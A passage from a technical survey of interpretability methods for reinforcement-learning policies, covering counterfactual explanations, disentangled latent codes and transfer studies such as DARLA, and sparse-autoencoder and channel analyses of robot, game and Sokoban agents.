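The second study asked 60 people to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was the defective player that couldn't see its own ship. The agents had similar scores and behaved so similarly that people couldn't reliably tell them apart by watching. Half the participants saw generated counterfactuals. The other half saw real frames in which the agent had acted differently, chosen for being most similar to the original frame according to the agent's activations.

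| | Generated frames | Nearest real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flawed agent before the explanation | 57% | 63% |
| Found it after the explanation | 90% | 47% |
| Named the flaw after the explanation | 60% | 17% |

Real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, which made the relevant change hard to see. The drop from 63 to 47 per cent wasn't statistically significant, but the real frames clearly didn't help the way the generated ones did. For a flaw of this kind, the generated frames were useful despite their imperfections.

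The task suited the method because the flawed agent's ship never moved in its counterfactuals. Olson and colleagues also used a stronger setting for that agent to make the changes in its images easier to see. A policy that uses information about every object but overweights one would be harder to diagnose.

Huber and colleagues tried a more demanding task with three Pac-Man agents. They rewarded one for eating power pills and one for avoiding ghosts, while the third learned from the normal score and chased the valuable blue ghosts. Participants had to identify the object that mattered most to each agent. They averaged 0.8 out of 3 points without counterfactuals, 1.18 with images from Olson and colleagues' method, and 1.65 with images from Huber and colleagues' generator. The last score was significantly better than either of the others.

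Understanding the agents' goals didn't help people choose between them. When Huber and colleagues asked which agent would score more points or survive longer, neither kind of counterfactual made a significant difference. They suggest that the choice also requires knowledge of the game, since an agent that survives longer can score less than one that hunts ghosts. People who saw only the original frames were more satisfied than those who saw the older method's images.

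The older images usually failed to change the agents' actions as intended, yet people who saw them scored somewhat higher than people who saw none. User studies and tests on the agent can therefore produce different results for the same explanation, so one cannot replace the other.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several more recent methods explain a trained policy without learning a code for its images. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) still uses a mimic tree, trained with DAgger so that it also learns what to do after its own mistakes. However, a tree needs readable inputs.

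Elashkin and Grumberg avoid inconsistent latents by using the game's true variables. They also map the surrounding states in which the action stays the same. The resulting map shows which variables the policy ignores near a particular decision, which a single counterfactual can't show.

Other work changes the sequence of events instead of a single frame. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a world model to generate the trajectory a user might have expected. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for alternative sequences of continuous actions, and notes that counterfactuals have so far been studied less in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning.

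*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) directly addresses the problem of multiple explanations. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues add a small random shift to each action the policy chooses and record the total reward. From these experiments they learn a single variable that summarizes the states and actions of an episode and whose changes account for changes in the reward. This variable must respond to the shifts in the same way as the full system does.

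They prove that if a summary meets this requirement exactly, it is unique apart from rescaling and adding a constant. The proof assumes additive noise with certain properties, shifts that can affect every state and action variable, and a summary that has some effect on the reward. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, on a pendulum and a table-tennis robot, they shift only the actions and fit the summary approximately, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

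Kekić and colleagues intervene on the policy's actions, which gives stronger grounds for causal claims than fitting a tree to recorded frames. But their summary explains why the policy succeeds or fails, not how it chooses its actions. In Breakout, for example, it might show that moving the paddle too late lowers the score without showing whether the policy was following the ball.

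## Transfer to changed environments as indirect evidence

Editing a latent and recording the action directly tests whether a policy relies on that latent. It is often easier to change something in the environment, such as the colour of an object, and see whether the policy still works. A policy that acts on separate factors should cope with a change in a factor that doesn't matter for its task, so good transfer might be a sign that a policy uses separate factors. This evidence is weak, however, and in a study of more than 10,000 policies, disentanglement was almost unrelated to transfer.

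### From a changed colour to separate factors

Suppose a robot learns to reach for red and green cubes, and then has to reach for a blue one. The argument that a disentangled code will help has four premises:

1. The encoder gives the cube's position and its colour separate latents.
2. The colour makes no difference to which actions earn reward.
3. Training has taught the policy to ignore the colour latent.
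4. When the cube is blue, the encoder still gives the position latents the right values.

If all four conditions hold, the robot will reach for the blue cube as well as for the red one. But it could also reach the blue cube even if some of them don't hold. Its latent code might leave out colour and still mix the positions of the cube and the arm in every latent. A test that changes only the colour wouldn't reveal this mixing.

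Even a code that includes the colour can be entangled without any effect on transfer. The first layer of a policy network usually computes weighted sums of the latents, $Wz$. If a rotation $U$ entangles the code, a network with the weights $WU^\top$ computes the same sums from $Uz$. Every policy on the disentangled code therefore has an equivalent policy on the rotated code that takes the same action in every state, whatever the colour of the cube. The two policies get the same transfer score, although training may find one more easily than the other.

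Good transfer is weaker evidence that a policy uses separate factors when other policies often transfer well too. Suppose that policies using separate factors transfer well 90 per cent of the time, and other policies 70 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of policy equally likely should be only 56 per cent confident that a policy uses separate factors after seeing it transfer well.

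Poor transfer is also hard to interpret. In the thought experiment from DARLA, an agent trains with oranges in blue rooms and apples in red ones. Let $f$ be 1 for an orange and −1 for an apple, and let $r$ be 1 for a blue room and −1 for a red one. The two latents are perfectly disentangled, but $f = r$ in every training frame, so any rule

$$w_f f + w_r r \quad \text{with} \quad w_f + w_r = 1$$

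predicts the reward perfectly. A linear model that starts with zero weights and learns by gradient descent gives each latent a weight of one half, because the two always receive the same correction. For an orange in a red room it then computes $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$ and has no preference. This agent acts on separate factors, and an explanation in terms of fruit and room would be faithful, yet it fails the transfer test because the third premise is false.

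The fourth premise can also fail. An encoder that has never processed a blue cube may encode its position incorrectly, and the robot will then miss the cube even if it uses the position latents correctly.

### How DARLA worked

Higgins and colleagues designed DARLA to find out whether disentangled codes help policies transfer. They trained a policy on DARLA's frozen code in a source environment, then tested it in a changed target environment without further training.

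The first environment was DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D game. The agent had 60 seconds to collect objects in a room, with a reward of 1 for each can or balloon and −1 for each hat or cake. During policy training, hats and cans appeared only in a green room, while balloons and cakes appeared in green and pink rooms. In the test, hats and cans appeared in the pink room.

This was an easier problem than the one with oranges and apples. Both rooms contained rewarded and penalised objects, so the colour of the room couldn't predict the reward. The beta-VAE was also trained on frames that showed every object in both rooms, deliberately chosen so that object and room were uncorrelated. Only the policy faced a new combination, which made the fourth premise much more likely to hold.

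The ordinary beta-VAE failed in this game. At the values of beta needed to separate the factors, the objects disappeared from the reconstructions, like the ball in the earlier examples. Higgins and colleagues therefore stopped comparing images pixel by pixel. They first trained a denoising autoencoder, which receives a frame with a random rectangle blanked out and has to restore the original. They hoped that filling in the gaps would force this network to learn what the scene contains. Then they froze it and trained the beta-VAE to minimise

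$$\|J(\hat x) - J(x)\|^2 + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $J(x)$ stands for the activations of one of the denoising autoencoder's layers. An object that covers few pixels can still change these activations a great deal, so leaving it out becomes more costly. However, which objects survive now depends on what the denoising autoencoder happened to learn.

DARLA's objective is not a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so setting beta to 1 does not give an ordinary VAE. DARLA used a beta of 1 in DeepMind Lab. For comparison, Higgins and colleagues trained a deliberately entangled code with a beta of 0.1.

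In the second environment, a Jaco robot arm had to reach for an object. An ordinary beta-VAE with pixel errors was good enough here, with a beta of 175 for DARLA and 1 for the entangled code. It learned from 4 million simulated frames in which the arm reached towards random points, so that the positions of arm and object were independent. The policy also trained in simulation. It was then tested in a simulation with different camera positions and new object colours, and separately on the real arm.

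### What the entangled code shows

The table gives the average reward per episode in the target environments. Higgins and colleagues repeated the DeepMind Lab test with three learning algorithms. DQN estimates action values, A3C trains a policy together with a critic, and episodic control looks up the returns of the most similar states in its memory.

| Encoder | Lab, DQN | Lab, A3C | Lab, episodic control | Jaco, new simulation | Jaco, real arm |
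|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate pre-training | 1.86 | 5.32 | −0.41 | 97.6 | 94.6 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 7.83 | 6.74 | 5.59 | 85.2 | 100.7 |
| Entangled beta-VAE | 3.45 | 15.66 | 5.69 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| DARLA | 10.25 | 19.70 | 11.41 | 100.9 | 108.2 |
| DARLA, encoder not frozen | 13.36 | 1.40 | – | 86.6 | 99.3 |

DARLA beat the other frozen codes in every column. Higgins and colleagues report a median improvement of 270 per cent over the baseline, which is the figure for A3C in DeepMind Lab, from 5.32 to 19.70. On the robot arm the improvements were 3 and 14 per cent. A3C's gain over the entangled code was only 26 per cent, so most of its improvement came from using a beta-VAE at all rather than from the higher beta.

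When policy training could also change the encoder, DQN's score rose to 13.36 and A3C's fell to 1.40, a difference that Higgins and colleagues leave for future work. In the source environment, DARLA's policies, whose encoders were frozen, scored roughly 20 per cent lower than policies that could adjust their encoders.

The entangled code differed from DARLA's in how many latents it used, as well as in entanglement. On the Jaco task, DARLA used only 8 of its 32 latents to carry information about the frame, while the entangled code used all 32. In DeepMind Lab the numbers were 20 and 32. Higgins and colleagues find it surprising that DARLA transferred better with less information, but the missing information may be the reason, because a policy can't pick up misleading details that its code has dropped.

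A stricter control would apply a random rotation to DARLA's own latents before training the policy, as the masking experiment did with MountainCar's variables. The rotated code would contain the same information in an entangled form. If policies transferred equally well on both codes, separation couldn't be the reason for DARLA's advantage.

Episodic control estimates each action's value from the returns of the ten stored states nearest to the current one. Rotating the latent space doesn't change which states are nearest, so the agent would take the same actions. Having one factor per latent therefore can't explain why DARLA scored 11.41 with this algorithm and the entangled code scored 5.69. The difference must come from what each code keeps and how far apart it places different frames.

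Higgins and colleagues also varied beta and found a correlation of 0.6 between disentanglement and transfer in DeepMind Lab. To score disentanglement, they trained linear classifiers to recognise the room and the object from the latents, using some pairings of room and object, and measured accuracy on the others. But this score is itself a test of transfer to new pairings, so the correlation is between two kinds of transfer. Rotating the latents also doesn't change what a linear classifier can do, and Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures disentangling only "up to linearity".

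DARLA's evidence about its policies is the reward they earned. Its evaluation doesn't test whether the agent's action stays the same when the room latent is changed and the object latents are held fixed, although the frozen latent code would have made this simple to do.

### A test with 11,520 policies

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, studied the same question on a much larger scale. OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning conditions that training didn't cover. The agent controlled a three-jointed robot finger that could touch and push a cube. The scene had seven factors: the three joint angles, the cube's colour and orientation, and its position along two axes.

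They trained 240 codes with ten latents each. Half came from beta-VAEs, with beta set to 1, 2 or 4, and half from Ada-GVAE, the weakly supervised method that learns from pairs of images. The codes ranged from entangled to almost perfectly disentangled. They trained 20 policies per code to reach the cube, 4,800 in all. Pushing the cube to a target took about ten times as much computing, so they trained only 960 policies for that task, on 96 of the codes. They then repeated both sets with an extra penalty on the policy's weights, bringing the total to 11,520 policies.

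The encoders trained on simulated images with cubes of eight colours, and the policies trained on only four of those colours. One test used the other four, which the encoder had seen in training but the policy had not. This resembles DARLA's test in DeepMind Lab. A harder test used colours that neither had seen. Further tests replaced the cube with a sphere or moved the policy to a real robot.

On the reaching task, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with reward for colours that were new to the policy but not to the encoder. At the end of training, the rank correlations for the DCI, MIG and SAP scores were between about 0.1 and 0.2. Träuble and colleagues found no significant correlation on either task for colours that were new to the encoder.

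Even the weak correlation may have had another source. More disentangled codes also tended to be more informative, meaning that a small network could predict the true factors from them more accurately. Träuble and colleagues predicted each code's reward from the rewards of the five codes closest to it in accuracy, then subtracted the prediction from the actual reward. The remaining reward had no positive correlation with disentanglement. They conclude that disentanglement itself doesn't seem to help these policies generalise.

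Adjusting for accuracy could hide a real benefit of disentanglement. If separating the factors makes them easy for a small network to learn, the adjustment also removes part of the effect of disentanglement. That would matter to an engineer who wants robust policies. It matters less for interpretation, because the benefit would then come from how easily a network can extract the factors, which can be just as easy from an entangled code.

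Codes with high disentanglement scores did help early in training. After 20,000 steps on the reaching task, the correlation between DCI and reward on the training colours was about 0.5, but it had almost vanished by 400,000 steps. Higgins and colleagues also saw faster learning with more disentangled codes. In the larger study, adjusting for informativeness removed most of this early correlation as well.

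The experiment with the extra penalty was the one most likely to show a benefit from disentanglement. Ordinary training does not favor separate latents, since the policy network's first layer can undo a rotation. Träuble and colleagues added an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the first layer's weights, which does change under rotation. For example, if a policy needs a single factor with a weight of 1, the sum is 1 when one latent holds that factor and about 1.41 when a 45-degree rotation spreads it over two. The penalty improved transfer in general, but its benefit had no clear link with disentanglement.

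A simple test of the encoder predicted transfer much better. Träuble and colleagues trained a small network to read the factors from the code on images with some colours, then measured its errors on images with other colours. For colours new to the encoder, the rank correlation between these errors and the policies' reward on the reaching task reached about 0.9 in strength. The test resembles the "disentanglement" score in DARLA, which also trained a classifier on some combinations and tested it on others. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, policies tended to transfer better when a simple readout did, but only Träuble and colleagues compared this kind of test with standard disentanglement scores.

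The tests with the sphere show that transfer may be weak evidence about which factors an encoder represents. Shape never varied in the encoders' training images, so nothing in their training would have led them to represent it in a latent. Yet when the sphere had one of the cube's training colours, every reaching policy brought the finger to within 5 centimetres of it on average. With colours new to the encoder, almost 70 per cent of the policies still did. On the real robot, about 80 per cent of 50 policies, chosen for their encoders' scores on the readout test, brought the finger to within 5 centimetres of green and blue cubes. Adding noise to the images during the encoder's training helped with the harder shifts, including the move to the real robot.

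These results also have limits. The policies received the joint angles directly, so it mattered less whether the latent code represented the arm and the cube separately. The simulated tests changed only the object's colour and shape, which did not affect the task. The only evidence about the policies is again their reward. Policies trained with the L1 penalty may depend on only a few latents, so they would be a good starting point for testing which latents a policy uses.

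### Transfer without separate latents

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) explains part of this pattern. The study tested whether networks can correctly infer the factors of an image when familiar factors take new values or combinations. It involved no policies or reward, and covered 17 methods and more than 2,000 models on four datasets, including dSprites, Shapes3D and photographs of objects on a robot arm.

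Training used about 30 per cent of the images. The composition test held out certain combinations of values, such as large hearts, though the training images included other large shapes and hearts of other sizes. The interpolation test held out values in the middle of a factor's range, and the extrapolation test held out values beyond it. Four of the methods aimed at disentanglement: beta-VAE, Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and PCL. For these, Schott and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a small network to predict the factors from its latents. The other methods learned to predict the factors directly from labelled images.

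Performance generally dropped when factors took new values, especially on the photographs, and the disentanglement methods did worse than the directly supervised ones. When a factor went beyond its training range, the networks tended to predict values inside that range. For example, if training covers sizes from 1 to 5, a network may predict a size of 4 for an object of size 8.

However, when only one factor had a new value, the networks still predicted the others fairly well, although less consistently than usual. This was also true of ordinary supervised networks, which were not trained to represent one factor per latent. Such a network could give the right position for a cube of a new colour, and a policy built on it would reach the cube. Image networks can therefore be robust to a changed colour without being trained to separate the factors.

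Among the four disentanglement methods, the disentanglement score correlated at 0.63 with accuracy on the readout task, although this varied between datasets and tests. The correlation is much higher than the one with reward for robot policies, but Schott and colleagues didn't adjust for informativeness in the same way. They also measured disentanglement on both training and test images, and a code that stays separate on new images already transfers in part.

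They confirmed this with an artificial code that listed the true factors of every image, in shuffled order and with some signs flipped. The readout network generalised almost perfectly on it, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. So a fully disentangled code would support transfer if it remained disentangled in the new conditions. The proofs that a method can identify the factors don't guarantee that it will, because they apply only to the training distribution.

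Pre-training an encoder on images can make transfer worse. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents using autoencoders pre-trained on images from the task itself transferred less well than agents that learned their encoders from scratch. The comparison doesn't measure disentanglement, but its result differs from the pattern in DeepMind Lab, where every agent with a frozen encoder beat the agent without one.

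### Factors from time, shared causes and actions

A beta-VAE has to learn the factors by reconstructing images from a limited code. Some other methods use the structure of an agent's experience, which should help with transfer if those methods recover the real factors more reliably.

Time is one source of this structure, because objects change at different rates. Suppose the paddle and the ball have independent positions $a$ and $b$, each with a variance of 1. From one frame to the next, the paddle's position has a correlation of 0.9 with its previous value and the ball's has a correlation of 0.5. Rotate them to get

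$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Within a frame, $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated, so unordered images don't reveal the mixing. But $u$ has a correlation of $(0.9 - 0.5)/2 = 0.2$ with $v$ in the next frame. Only the unrotated code has latents that don't help to predict one another. If both objects had a frame-to-frame correlation of 0.9, the order of the frames wouldn't reveal the mixing either.

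PCL trains a classifier to tell real successive frames from frames paired at random. SlowVAE assumes that most factors change little from one frame to the next. Both can provably recover the factors under their assumptions, but like the other methods, they did poorly on new factor values in the tests by Schott and colleagues. *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the use of temporal structure to reinforcement-learning agents and evaluates the learned representation with a disentanglement metric. Such a metric compares latents with factors but doesn't measure how the policy responds to them.

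A skilled policy can also make changes over time an unreliable guide to which factors are separate. When the paddle follows the ball, the ball's position in one frame predicts the paddle's position in the next, so even the true factors help to predict one another.

*Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a measure that can allow for such dependence. The conditional mutual information of $X$ and $Y$ given $Z$ is

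$$I(X;Y|Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x,y|z)}{p(x|z)\,p(y|z)}\right].$$

Conditional mutual information measures how much learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ when $Z$ is already known. Suppose two factors are correlated only because the same influence acts on both. The influence has a variance of 4, and each factor adds independent noise with a variance of 1, all normally distributed. The factors then have a correlation of 0.8 and share 0.51 nats of information. Their sum and difference share none, so a penalty on ordinary mutual information favours a code that stores the sum and difference over the correct code, which stores each factor separately. Given the common influence, the two factors share no information either, so a penalty on conditional mutual information is zero for the correct code.

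In this example, the sum and difference are also independent given the influence, because the two noises have the same variance. Conditioning therefore removes the mixed code's advantage but does not give the correct code an advantage. If the noises had different variances, the penalty would favour the correct code. For an agent, the recent past is a natural choice for $Z$. Given the last few frames, the next movements of the ball and the paddle depend on each other much less than their positions do over a whole game.

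Another way to find factors is through the effects of actions, which Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues compare with the effect of doing nothing. Their method has no decoder. A network scores how plausible each latent's next value is after a given action, then adds up the scores. Training uses these scores for three tasks: picking the real next observation out of a batch, identifying which action connected two observations, and distinguishing each action's effects from those of other actions.

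The first two tasks make the code keep the information needed to predict the effects of actions, but they don't separate the factors, because rotated latents would perform equally well on both tasks. The third task encourages each latent to specialise in what one action changes.

The first task, picking out the real next observation, could hurt transfer. A room's colour stays fixed during an episode but differs between episodes, so it helps identify the real next observation, much as the clock did in Boxing. The code may then keep colour, an irrelevant factor that a policy could learn to depend on.

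To test the latents, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues trained a small network to predict each true factor from each latent separately. Ideally, every factor would have an $R^2$ of 1 with one latent and 0 with the rest. Their results on the three grid environments come from this test, which measures how well the latents match the factors but does not involve a policy.

They want the factors mainly because some planning algorithms can learn from far less experience when given them. Such an algorithm keeps a separate model of how each factor changes, so its predictions would use the factors by design, and nobody would have to infer this from transfer. The resulting policy could still combine the factors in ways that are hard to interpret.

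## Features taken from the policy itself or named in advance

A beta-VAE learns from images, so anyone who uses its latents to explain a policy has to show separately that the policy responds to them. Researchers can shorten that step by looking for features in the policy's own activations, which the policy has certainly computed, or by listing objects and relations before training and building a policy that receives only those as input. In both cases, the features still have to predict the policy's actions, change those actions when edited, and be named correctly.

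### Finding objects inside a CoinRun agent

In an early example from 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network for about 2 billion steps on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The player dodges saws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The researchers then investigated which objects raised or lowered the network's value estimate, which is roughly the chance of reaching the coin.

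They used a form of attribution called integrated gradients. Let $a$ be the activations of a hidden layer and $F$ the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is $F(a)$. The attribution is

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(t a)\,dt .$$

This method raises the activations from zero to their actual values and adds up what each activation contributes along the way. The contributions sum to exactly $F(a) - F(0)$. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to compress these attributions into a few features, each a direction in the layer's activations. They looked at the parts of frames where each direction was most active and gave it a label, such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" or "enemy moving left".

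To check two of these labels, they edited the network. For a feature with direction $v$, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received

$$h - \frac{v^\top h}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

in place of $h$, which removes the feature and leaves everything perpendicular to it. If the label is right and the agent relies on the feature, removing "buzzsaw" should make the agent run into saws and otherwise play as before. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

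| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

The predictions held, and they would have failed if the feature had been mislabelled or the agent hadn't relied on it. But a real, correctly named feature may still account for only part of what a policy uses about an object. When the researchers made the saws invisible in the game itself, the original agent failed 32.2 per cent of levels because of them. Removing the feature caused only about 39 per cent as many extra failures, so the agent must also detect saws in some other way.

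Interpretable features also depended on varied training. Two raters judged 10 to 21 per cent of features interpretable in agents trained on 1,000 levels, and 70 to 96 per cent in agents trained on 100,000, although the raters could partly guess which agent they were looking at. An agent that has memorised a few levels may have no object features, but a VAE trained on its frames could still produce a clean latent for every object. This is a good reason to look inside the policy.

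### Trees fitted to single neurons

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, apply disentanglement directly to a policy's neurons. Disentanglement scores need a list of true factors, and nobody has such a list for behaviour, so Wang and colleagues derive one from the policy. For each neuron, they train a decision tree to predict its activation from the true state of the environment. Each path from root to leaf is a set of conditions, such as "the pendulum is left of upright and swinging clockwise", and serves as a factor. The mimic trees on VAE latents instead predicted action values from features.

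Paths from different trees often overlap. A path for "moving fast" and one for "moving forward" will be active at many of the same moments, so a neuron that follows one will share information with the other. Wang and colleagues adjust the mutual information gap for this overlap:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(P_k)}\Big(I(z_{i(k)};P_k)-\max_{j\neq i(k)}\big[I(z_j;P_k)-I(z_j;P_k;P_{k(j)})\big]\Big).$$

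Here $P_k$ is a path, $i(k)$ is the neuron with the most information about it, and $P_{k(j)}$ is the path that neuron $j$ follows best. The last term discounts information that neuron $j$ has about $P_k$ only because $P_k$ overlaps with its own path.

The experiments covered six kinds of small network on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a simulated half-cheetah run, and steering a car from camera images. The networks were trained by reinforcement learning on the first two tasks and on recorded driving for the third. They included fully connected networks, several recurrent types, and the neural circuit policy, a compact design inspired by the nervous systems of worms.

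| Network | Half-cheetah: gap | Half-cheetah: paths per neuron | Driving: gap | Driving: paths per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.182 | 5.66 | 0.135 | 4.88 |
| GRU | 0.183 | 5.78 | 0.161 | 3.88 |
| LSTM | 0.145 | 5.62 | 0.195 | 4.25 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.188 | 6.00 | 0.159 | 5.25 |
| CfC | 0.160 | 5.94 | 0.139 | 5.50 |
| Neural circuit policy | 0.216 | 3.94 | 0.390 | 4.12 |

The neural circuit policy had the highest gap on all three tasks, although its lead on the half-cheetah was smaller than its standard deviation of 0.042 over five seeds. Some of its neurons were easy to describe. In the half-cheetah, one followed the phases of the stride, and another peaked when a foot landed too early or the robot began to flip forward.

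Wang and colleagues conclude that policies with more disentangled neurons are more interpretable to people, but they didn't test this with people. They measured the number and length of the paths and the number of new symbols in them, because an earlier study had linked such measures to people's response time and satisfaction. In the driving task, the gap had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 with these measures. That comparison covers only six networks, and a rank correlation of 0.77 among six items has a p-value of about 0.10. The gap and the path counts also come from the same trees, which may explain some of the correlation.

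The trees are useful for labelling neurons because each path is a precise condition on the state, which anyone with a simulator can check. But they can use only the state variables that someone chose to record. If a neuron in a driving policy responds to shadows on the road and shadows weren't recorded, its tree can only approximate the response using variables such as heading and lane position. The scores are also calculated without changing any neurons, so, like a probe's accuracy, they can't show that the policy uses a given neuron.

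### Sparse autoencoders on policy activations

Fitting a tree to each neuron works best if each neuron represents one quantity, which is less likely in large networks. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many.

For example, a layer with two activations can represent three quantities if they are rarely present together. Each quantity is assigned a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. Neither activation has a simple meaning, but when only one quantity is present, the direction of the activation vector identifies it and the vector's length gives its strength.

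A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a code $z$ with many more entries than $h$, none of them negative, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i ,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries above zero. Another version keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses this version on a robot policy, with 2,048 features of which at most 64 are active at once.

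A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from a long list of features, most of which are off for any given input, whereas a beta-VAE rebuilds images from a few latents that are usually all in use. The sparse autoencoder's penalty, like the L1 penalty on policy weights described earlier, changes when the code is rotated, so it favours some directions over others. Because the autoencoder takes the policy's own activations as input, it can't add a feature for an object that the layer doesn't represent at all. But the directions come from a second training process, and the policy's later layers may combine or divide the activations differently.

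*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent whose task has a known hidden variable. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent puts nine objects into four buckets. One of two rules determines which bucket accepts each shape, and no shape has the same bucket under both rules. The agent is never told which rule applies, only whether each move was accepted. A good player tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the game rejects it. The policy, a six-layer transformer trained first on example moves and then with reward, often played this way.

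The autoencoder's loss had an extra term for how well the code predicted the policy's action scores, so fidelity to the policy was part of its training. Tan and colleagues then looked for features that matched the shape or bucket in the agent's chosen move. They kept those with a precision of at least 0.8, meaning that the concept was present in at least 80 per cent of the decisions where the feature was active. At least one selected feature was active in every decision where a bucket concept was present, and in 78.5 per cent of decisions where a shape concept was present.

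The selected features are less reliable as a group than individually. When any feature selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51 per cent of the time. This can happen even though each feature is precise. Suppose four features are all active on the same 80 decisions for bucket 2, and each is also active on 20 decisions for other buckets, with no overlap between features. Each has a precision of 0.8, but as a group they are active on 80 decisions for bucket 2 and 80 for other buckets. The high recall for buckets therefore doesn't mean that someone could use these features to tell which bucket the agent chose.

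A feature for "bucket 2" also describes the action, not the reason for it. A feature for the rule the agent is currently following would be more useful. Some features come close. One was active when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. This is consistent with a first guess under one of the rules. Switching the feature off and checking whether the agent opens differently would test that interpretation, but the analysis covers saved activations and doesn't intervene on the policy.

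People can also judge labels directly. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024) group a policy's features into clusters during training and give the cluster's code to the policy as an extra input. Fifteen people watched clips sorted by cluster and rated three statements about how interpretable the clusters were on a five-point scale. The average was above 4 for every statement in Ninja and Jumper, but for only one of the three in FruitBot. These ratings suggest that the clusters have recognisable content, but they don't measure how the policy's actions depend on the cluster code. Training with the clusters may also have changed the policy's features.

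### Switching sparse features off in robot policies

Much of the work from 2026 concerns robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes how to intervene on them. For example, to switch off a feature with activation 3 and direction $d$, the experimenter subtracts $3d$ from the policy's activations. This keeps the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so poor reconstruction does not itself damage the policy.

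A more general edit multiplies the feature's activation by a chosen number, which can weaken, strengthen or reverse it. It has no effect on a feature that is off, because any multiple of zero is zero. Experimenters can therefore use it to test whether a policy depends on an active feature, but not whether turning on an inactive one would produce the behaviour its label suggests. For example, they might want to turn on a feature labelled "ball on the left" when the ball is on the right, to see whether the paddle moves left. They would have to add the feature's direction to the policy's activations, which may produce activations that never occur in play.

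*SteerAct* (2026) reports that Swann and colleagues have shown that single sparse features can encode recognisable movements and change a robot's behaviour. Two other papers are more cautious. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), features that seem to relate to future states did better than controls using random directions and recordings in shuffled order, but the paper treats this as evidence of association, not of influence on the robot. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that sparse features are perfectly disentangled. It scores them against events extracted from the robot's behaviour without the autoencoder, so the list of labels doesn't depend on which features the autoencoder learned.

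Retraining the autoencoder can change the features, as it can with a VAE. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders with the ordinary penalty learn more consistent features across random starts than some that keep only the $K$ largest entries. A researcher who trains only one autoencoder on a policy can't tell which of its features another run would reproduce. Retraining the policy could also change the features, because the second policy may solve the task differently.

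### Reading plans from a Sokoban agent

The most complete tests of this kind use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent convolutional network with about 1.3 million parameters, trained on reward alone. Its hidden state has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board.

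*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the 32 numbers at each square. The researchers chose among autoencoders that explained more than 90 per cent of the variance, partly by manually checking for interpretable features. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then found that they could read much of the plan without an autoencoder. In many channels, which they call path channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will later move from that square in a particular direction.

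They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels. Of the remaining 37, some hold the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning. To test the classification, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute the channels from the current observation. This keeps the activations closer to normal than setting them to zero throughout. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

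They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, which they chose in advance according to the labels. The table gives the success rate over 10,000 steps of play and the rate for edits based on linear probes.

| Edited feature | Intended action taken |
|---|---|
| Next action, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
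| Linear probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Linear probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

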